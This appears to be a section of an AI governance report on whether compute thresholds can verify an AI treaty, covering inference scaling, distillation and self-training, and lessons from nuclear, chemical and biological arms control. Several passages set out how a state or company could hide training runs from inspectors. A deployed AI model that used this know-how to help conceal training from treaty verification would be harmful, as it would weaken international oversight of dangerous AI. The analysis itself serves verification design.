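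Longer reasoning after training does not add to a model's total training compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Such increases in inference are technically possible, since OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute on a task as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

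*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project at MIRI, checked this argument against public test results. To reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed far more reasoning than models trained with about 10²⁵. Ruiloba Portilla reports a 25-fold difference, though the paper's token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by only about 14-fold. If either rate held, 10,000 times more inference would replace between 700 and 3,000 times more training, which fits Ord's example fairly well.

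The better objection is that the rate does not hold throughout. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising after some amount of reasoning, and models with more training did better at every level of inference. Smaller models may also gain less from extra reasoning on hard tasks, which matter most. OpenAI released two open models together, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a hard test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much from each increase in reasoning, but on an easier test the smaller one gained more.

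These results suggest that the jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ is unlikely for hard tasks, but a smaller jump is quite plausible. The data are sparse, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate. The useful amount of reasoning has also grown over time on most of the tests. The analysis leaves out repeated sampling, in which a model produces many answers and a checker keeps the best. A state looking for a working cyberattack could use repeated sampling, since it can test each attempt.

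How much this helps a covert project depends on how many answers it needs. Someone who needs a few good answers, perhaps about a biological weapon, can use a lot of computing on each one, but automating research takes a great many answers. In the earlier example, 290 hidden H100s could run 36 copies of a model. If each answer took 25 times as much computing, those chips would do the work of only one or two copies. Barnett likewise notes that dangerous amounts of inference might be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

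Ord suggests keeping the usual threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models that developers have trained to reason at length. Regulators could also test what a model can do when it has plenty of compute, and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers to take inference into account. These rules are reasonable for companies that cooperate, but inspectors cannot test a model that a state has hidden. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that researchers increasingly think training thresholds are still useful for choosing which models to examine but cannot work alone.

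### Training that looks like ordinary use

Much of the compute in reinforcement learning can go to generating attempts at problems, which a model does in the same way that it answers requests in ordinary use. Inspectors who find 10,000 chips producing mathematical proofs cannot tell from the power use whether the proofs are for a customer or for training a model. The owner could also store the proofs and train on them months later at another site.

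This weakens the earlier safeguard of giving small groups of chips only a slow link to the outside, which is fast enough for a model's answers but too slow for the corrections exchanged in training. In reinforcement learning, the answers are the training data, so most groups could produce answers and send them to a few chips elsewhere that do the learning. The improved parameters would still have to be sent back, which could take more than a day for a large model, so the groups would spend much of their time working with an outdated model. Inspectors could also fingerprint the parameters on chips that supposedly run a finished model, and ask for an explanation if they keep changing.

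According to Ansari, software that recognizes AI training has not yet been tested against deception, and it becomes less accurate when an owner splits the training among several cloud providers.

A large training run could be hidden among a company's ordinary uses of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a year in which it split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days would take about 3 percent of the half that served users. Such a run would be no easier to spot in the research half, because at the three companies Epoch AI examined, final training runs accounted for only a small fraction of spending on research compute. The rest paid for experiments and other work that may never lead to a released model.

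### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation causes a different problem. A student model learns from the answers of a stronger teacher model, but the student's compute total does not include the compute used to train the teacher.

The rule behind C ≈ 6ND implies about two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on one. A teacher model with a trillion parameters could therefore write a billion tokens of worked solutions for 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training a student model with 70 billion parameters on them would take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Both are well below MIRI's reporting limit of 10²² FLOP, even if training the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP. The student might learn much of one skill from a billion tokens, though not everything the teacher can do. The teacher's owner might be unable to distinguish the student's developer from other customers who send many queries.

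Ansari lists distillation among the ways to get around thresholds in existing laws. A regulator could add a share of the teacher model's compute to the student's total, but somebody would have to know which teacher the developer used and decide how large the share should be.

Preventing the first dangerous model would leave violators without a teacher model, but that protection would be weaker if a model could teach itself. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, taught itself Go by playing against itself and searching through many possible moves. DeepMind trained it to pick the moves its search had found, but without searching, and then repeated the process with the improved program. After 40 days, it played at a professional level without search and far better than any human with search.

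Ord describes how developers might do the same with language models by letting a model reason at length, training it to give the same answers quickly, and then letting the improved model reason at length again. In 2025, Ord had not seen a company do this successfully, and thought that the gains might soon run out or that each round might need a larger model. The method is also easier to use in Go, where the rules determine who has won, than in most research. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence of its use in public data but thinks the conditions for it are in place.

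One condition is cheap inference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that Hoffmann's rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget. The rule ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, and developers now train smaller models on much more text. Model size relative to the rule's recommendation has fallen by about half every 15 months. Ruiloba Portilla also estimates that the cost of achieving a given score on one collection of tests has fallen by a median of 73× a year, with wide variation. The same hidden chips can therefore produce more training material each year.

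A model that teaches itself would still use compute, and Ord notes that the EU's rules count this practice as part of its training. A treaty could do the same, but inspectors would then have to distinguish the practice from the other text a data center produces. Companies could also keep the improved models for their own use, so outsiders might not learn how capable they had become.

### What inspectors can still count

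Leading developers have continued to need more chips. Epoch's central estimates for the five it studied ranged from about 615,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's computing power had grown about 17-fold in two years. In data from Mertens and colleagues, the share of the best model's performance due to compute rose from 77 to 88 percent. Those data end in March 2025, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning also run on chips. A country with few chips would still struggle to build the most capable systems, and inspectors can identify such a country by counting its chips.

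The compute used in a particular run is less informative. Mertens and colleagues found that, even before reasoning models became common, efficiency differed 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from the main developers, after adjusting for developer and date. The tenfold gain from reasoning comes on top of this. If the yearly estimates of improvement in methods do not already include that gain, it shortens the time a threshold remains useful by roughly one to two years.

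The parties could respond by setting the training limit much lower, which would leave more room for error but catch many harmless models. They could also limit the number of chips at each site, or make owners account for all their computation, whether they call it training or use. Either of these rules would have less influence on how developers divide computation between training and use, and would be harder to evade by moving work from one to the other. But it would also restrict or expose everyday use of AI, which a limit on training was supposed to leave alone.

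## What past arms treaties show about known and changing techniques

Countries have enriched uranium by several different methods since 1945, but nuclear inspectors have kept good track of declared material because they count the uranium rather than the machines. They have been much worse at finding undeclared material. Treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear tests use other kinds of checks, and new techniques have affected each of them differently.

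### Counting the material

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors and usually to about 90 percent for a bomb. The other main bomb material, plutonium, forms inside reactors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they declare their nuclear material so that international inspectors can check it.

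The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans these checks around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for one bomb. It also estimates how quickly a state with all its equipment ready could turn each material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Target for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
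| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials, as pure compounds | As above | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

These targets are not very strict. A state that took some metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the parts before the next one. Baker reports that critics also consider the quantities two to eight times too high. Even so, Baker found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under the treaty's standard inspections.

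Counting uranium works with any enrichment method, because no method can extract more uranium-235 than the ore contains. To get 25 kilograms of uranium-235, a state needs at least 3.5 metric tons of natural uranium. A better method can save electricity, space and money, but it cannot lower that minimum.

There is no comparable known minimum for the compute needed for a dangerous model. The critics think the nuclear quantities are off by at most a factor of eight. If AI methods improve 3× a year, a compute threshold would be off by that much in less than two years.

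### From diffusion to centrifuges

The first big American enrichment plant, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, a process called gaseous diffusion. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, on the plant's size. At its wartime peak it had about 12,000 workers and 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, centrifuges, which separate the gas by spinning it, had made much smaller plants possible. A centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

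A thoroughly understood technique can still be hard to detect. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2004) concluded that small secret enrichment plants had become far easier to build and run than experts had suggested 25 years earlier. Kemp, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, calls detecting a secret centrifuge program "enormously difficult".

Knowing the technique helped in one way, because intelligence agencies knew which parts a centrifuge program had to buy. In 2003 the United States and its allies stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons program soon afterwards. But this approach depends on the buyer needing foreign suppliers. Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programs and said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries had developed the technology independently.

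Satellites can find a data center with 29,000 H100s, as they can a diffusion plant. A cluster of 16 is harder to find, more like a hall of centrifuges. The important difference from uranium enrichment is that many countries can make a centrifuge, but very few factories can make an advanced AI chip. Baker counts this concentration as an advantage for AI inspectors. The advantage will last only as long as advanced chips remain hard to make and dangerous models still require many of them.

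Kemp concludes that governments should focus less on technology and more on why states want nuclear weapons. Most countries that could have built a bomb, such as Italy and Sweden, chose not to. That is encouraging but probably a poor guide to AI, because a country gains little from a bomb unless it feels threatened or wants the prestige, whereas it could make money from a more capable AI model even without enemies.

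### The old method in Iraq

During the Second World War, the United States also enriched uranium with calutrons, machines that use magnetic fields to separate a beam of uranium atoms by mass. Diffusion was more efficient, and according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory only one calutron at the site was still operating by 1946. Iraq revived the method in secret in the 1980s. Calutrons were inefficient, but Iraq could build much of the equipment itself, and few people abroad still expected anyone to use the method.

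The world learned how far Iraq's nuclear weapons program had advanced only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks driving away with the calutrons' huge magnets while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Part of the program had operated in buildings next to the ones inspectors had been visiting.

Iraq's use of calutrons, an unfashionable enrichment method, only partly explains why inspectors missed its secret program. Under the rules of the time, inspectors checked declared material and had very little power to look for secret plants of any kind. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report such plants, and that most states could not manage the whole process alone. Inspectors would probably have missed a hidden centrifuge plant too. Using calutrons mainly helped Iraq avoid detection by foreign intelligence agencies, which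 were watching for purchases of more modern equipment.

After 1991, the IAEA set out to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This work led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept on top of the older rules. Those that do must report on uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any location at 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to collect stray particles of uranium.

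These measures hardly depend on how a state enriches uranium, because enriched particles can escape from a calutron as well as from a centrifuge. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, since a secret training run leaves no similar physical residue.

The stronger rules have had no known major failure, according to Baker, but few states have tested them. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons program while the Additional Protocol applied to it. Inspectors found traces of undeclared work at three Iranian sites, but Iran's limited cooperation kept them from learning the details.

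Iraq's example shows the risk of inspecting only for the expected route to advanced AI. A directory of data-center chips would be of little use against a state that revived a neglected approach and ran it on older hardware. The comparison is imperfect, because Iraq's old method needed enormous equipment and a lot of electricity. A neglected AI method would be more dangerous if it needed only a few chips, as Byrnes expects a brain-like method would.

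### Lasers and open research

Since the 1970s, scientists have also studied, mostly openly, how to enrich uranium with lasers tuned to affect only uranium-235. An efficient version could make secret plants even smaller.

After half a century of open research on uranium enrichment, nobody has published a method radically cheaper than centrifuges. The best-known laser processes seem to cost about as much, or more. Open research has therefore done little harm so far, but this may be luck, because no known law of physics rules out a much cheaper method.

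In 2004, soon after accepting the Additional Protocol, South Korea disclosed under the protocol's reporting rules that its scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium with lasers four years earlier. The rules cover enrichment research by any method, so the negotiators did not have to predict which one South Korea would try.

Governments can tolerate laser research partly because the need for uranium is a second safeguard. Even with a cheap laser in a basement, a violator would still need several tons of it. The need for chips can be a similar safeguard in AI, as long as every dangerous method requires thousands of them. Open research on training methods is riskier than laser research because it could remove this second safeguard as well.

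### Chemical weapons and the limits of a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a broad ban with lists of specific chemicals. The ban covers any toxic chemical, including newly invented ones, unless the owner has a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose.

Inspectors can't measure purpose, however, so their routine work relies mainly on three lists of named chemicals. The strictest list includes sarin, mustard gas and VX, and a state may hold no more than one metric ton in total of the chemicals on it. The other two lists cover chemicals with more industrial uses.

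In the 1970s and 1980s, Soviet chemists developed nerve agents, later known as Novichoks, that were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the program in the early 1990s, before the treaty took effect, but member states left the lists unchanged. In September 2017, the treaty's inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of the nearly 40,000 metric tons of chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, someone used a Novichok to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied responsibility.

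The treaty's members added Novichoks to the strictest list in November 2019, the first time they had extended it. In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was not on the extended list.

The chemical treaty's broad ban already covered both attacks. It gave governments grounds to call them crimes, but it did not specify what inspectors should look for beforehand. A compute threshold is like the treaty's lists, because inspectors can check it but inventors can get around it. MIRI's ban on superintelligence "by any means" is closer to the broad ban. It will not become outdated, but it is hard to inspect against. The chemical treaty suggests that an AI agreement would need both kinds of rule, and that the parties should expect the checkable one to become outdated.

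Another drawback of publicly listing forbidden chemicals is that it shows other governments, and perhaps terrorists, which ones are worth making. If an AI treaty banned a very efficient training method by name, it would draw attention to the method in the same way.

The treaty partly makes up for the limits of its lists by also covering plants based on how much they produce. Countries must declare any plant that makes more than 200 metric tons of unlisted organic chemicals a year, whatever its methods, and inspectors may visit it. An AI treaty could similarly open every large data center to inspection, and negotiators would not first have to decide which methods are dangerous. This would miss small sites, just as the chemical rule misses a laboratory making a few grams of poison.

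Any member of the chemical weapons treaty can also demand an inspection of a suspicious site, whether or not the site handles listed chemicals. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing or that rivals would demand inspections in return. If an AI treaty relied on such inspections to find unfamiliar methods, its members might use them less than its drafters expect.

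### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no list of banned agents and no inspectors. Its broad wording covers engineered organisms that nobody could make when governments wrote the treaty.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its bioweapons program, partly inside an ostensibly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

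A change of technique does not explain this failure, because several countries had studied anthrax as a weapon for decades and growing it took familiar equipment. Knowing the method did little to help other governments detect weapons work, since vaccine factories use similar tanks and foreign inspectors had no right to enter.

The program also shows that a large group can keep a secret for years. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people. If 30,000 employees had each independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the program, the chance of exposure would have been 95 percent. Yet it lasted about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. Many employees probably did not know what their work was for, and the state closely watched those who did. The earlier example, in which each member of a secret AI team has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, may therefore be far too optimistic for a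 closed society.

Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would probably miss violations and might expose the secrets of companies and defense laboratories. AI inspections would face much the same problems if dangerous models came to need only ordinary computers. At present, a large training run is much easier to recognize than a tank of anthrax, so the comparison applies more to a new technique than to the known route.

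### Nuclear tests

Test bans are the clearest case of a check that works whatever the technique. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and for a blast in hard rock seismologists use a rule close to

m ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the energy released, in kilotons of TNT. One kiloton gives a magnitude of about 4.5 and 100 kilotons about 6. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the bomb contains uranium or plutonium, or on how its designers arranged the parts.

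An international network of about 300 stations monitors the ground, sea and air for waves from nuclear tests, and samples the air for radioactive particles. Baker notes that it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. It operates even though the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force.

A country that cheats can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which may weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. A one-kiloton explosion would then register at a magnitude of about 3.1. Earthquakes of that size are far more common than larger ones, so analysts have more events to sort through. But muffling works the same way for every kind of bomb.

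Looking for the effects of a weapons test has a serious limit because some weapons need no test. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design, and South Africa built six bombs without a confirmed test. Countries with data from old tests can now use computer simulations to maintain their weapons.

AI has no signal comparable to a nuclear test. A large training run uses a lot of electricity, but so does running existing models for customers. Governments could watch for the effects of a secret model, such as a sudden wave of unusually skilled cyberattacks, but by then the model would already exist. A nuclear test also reveals a weapon that already exists, but the state still has to make material for every further bomb, whereas it could copy a model in minutes.

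### Whether the kind of technology matters more

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe explain the record differently. They rated 24 weapons technologies on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which they call integration. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and when the technology is widely used, they see more secrets. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described should therefore be worst for technologies with both problems.

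| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian? | Use | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, before about 1970 | No | Narrow | Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964 |
| Long-range rockets, after about 1970 | Yes | Narrow | The superpowers limited their missiles |
| Satellites and space weapons, before about 1970 | Yes | Narrow | The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit |
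| Satellites and space weapons, after about 1970 | No | Wide | Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |
| Nuclear technology | No | Narrow | States accepted close inspection |
| Biotechnology, since the 1950s | No | Wide | A ban without verification |
| Warships | Yes | Wide | Limits in 1922 and 1930, checked by each side's own intelligence |

A change of technique made rockets easier to verify. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Later, the missiles moved into underground silos, while the space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known launch centers. The United States could then tell them apart from a distance, and it stopped demanding inspections on the ground. With satellites, peaceful and military technology became harder to tell apart. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite and repair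 it could also wreck it.

Unlike the age of the techniques, the theory also explains why biological inspections were harder to agree on than nuclear ones. It also fits how the test bans treated civilian explosions. For a time, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to use nuclear explosions for civilian jobs such as mining. Seismometers cannot measure the purpose of an explosion, so a treaty the two countries signed in 1976 provided for inspectors to visit the sites of larger civilian explosions.

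Vaynman and Volpe's explanation fits Iraq less well. Nuclear technology stayed in the same category throughout, yet inspectors missed Iraq's program under the old rules and gained much stronger powers afterwards. Vaynman and Volpe were explaining which agreements states can reach and what inspections they accept, not how often inspectors catch cheats. Their sorting of technologies also relies on their own judgment, and some categories contain only a few technologies. Their explanation partly overlaps with the question of known techniques, because observers can only recognize a weapons program if they know what one looks like. For example, an analyst who has forgotten that calutrons exist would learn little from a photograph of a calutron magnet.

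Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst category, because military and civilian systems look alike and both will be widespread. They mainly consider limits on military AI, which would require inspectors to examine the software. A cap on all large training runs avoids part of this problem because it applies to civilian and military runs alike. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach in 1987, when they banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The ban applied whether or not a missile carried a nuclear warhead, so finding a single missile would prove a violation.

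But a general cap does not protect the secrets that inspectors might see while looking for a forbidden run. If that problem proves too hard, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with a technology instead of what they possess. That would require less inspection, but other states could respond only after the harm was done.

### What carries over from nuclear inspection

Baker finds several similarities between the nuclear case and an AI treaty based on chips. In both, the same equipment has lawful and forbidden uses, companies as well as governments need supervision, and inspectors can do much of their work by checking records. The nuclear record also shows that rivals will accept more intrusion than one might expect. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Under the later New START treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on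 a missile through a soft cover that hid their design.

The comparison with nuclear treaties is weakest where inspectors would have to find out what a computer is doing. Inspectors can check a limit on warheads by counting them under a cover, but counting chips doesn't show what code and data they are running, and nuclear inspectors have never had to verify code or data. Governments also accepted nuclear inspections after they had seen what the weapons could do, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 pushed them toward the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker and colleagues think a comparable shock, such as a terrorist attack that used AI, might produce cooperation fairly quickly, but a treaty that has to prevent the first AI disaster cannot rely on such a shock.

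Strong nuclear inspections grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors and later extended its checks to every declared facility. The first Soviet-American missile limits relied on satellites and other remote monitoring, and on-site inspections began 15 years later. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system that is easy to strengthen, and meanwhile developing verification methods that protect secrets.

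That approach takes time. Six years passed between the discovery in Iraq and the adoption of the Additional Protocol, and many states took much longer to accept it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use for only 75 of the 137 states under the stronger rules. If AI methods become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 730-fold in six years.

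The IAEA moved much faster where it already had the legal power to act. It started taking environmental samples and demanding earlier submission of design information without waiting for new treaties. Changes that needed approval by national legislatures took years longer. An AI inspectorate would similarly need the power from the start to revise thresholds and inspection methods, or each revision could be out of date before it took effect.

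The nuclear rule about proof may suit AI best. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council without showing that the state is building a bomb. It is enough that inspectors cannot verify that nuclear material is in peaceful use, and a refusal to admit them can count as grounds. An AI treaty could treat unexplained chip time the same way, so inspectors would not have to recognize a new method to report it. But Baker adds that in practice the IAEA tends to report only cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. An AI inspectorate would probably be just as cautious, and it might have only weeks to decide.
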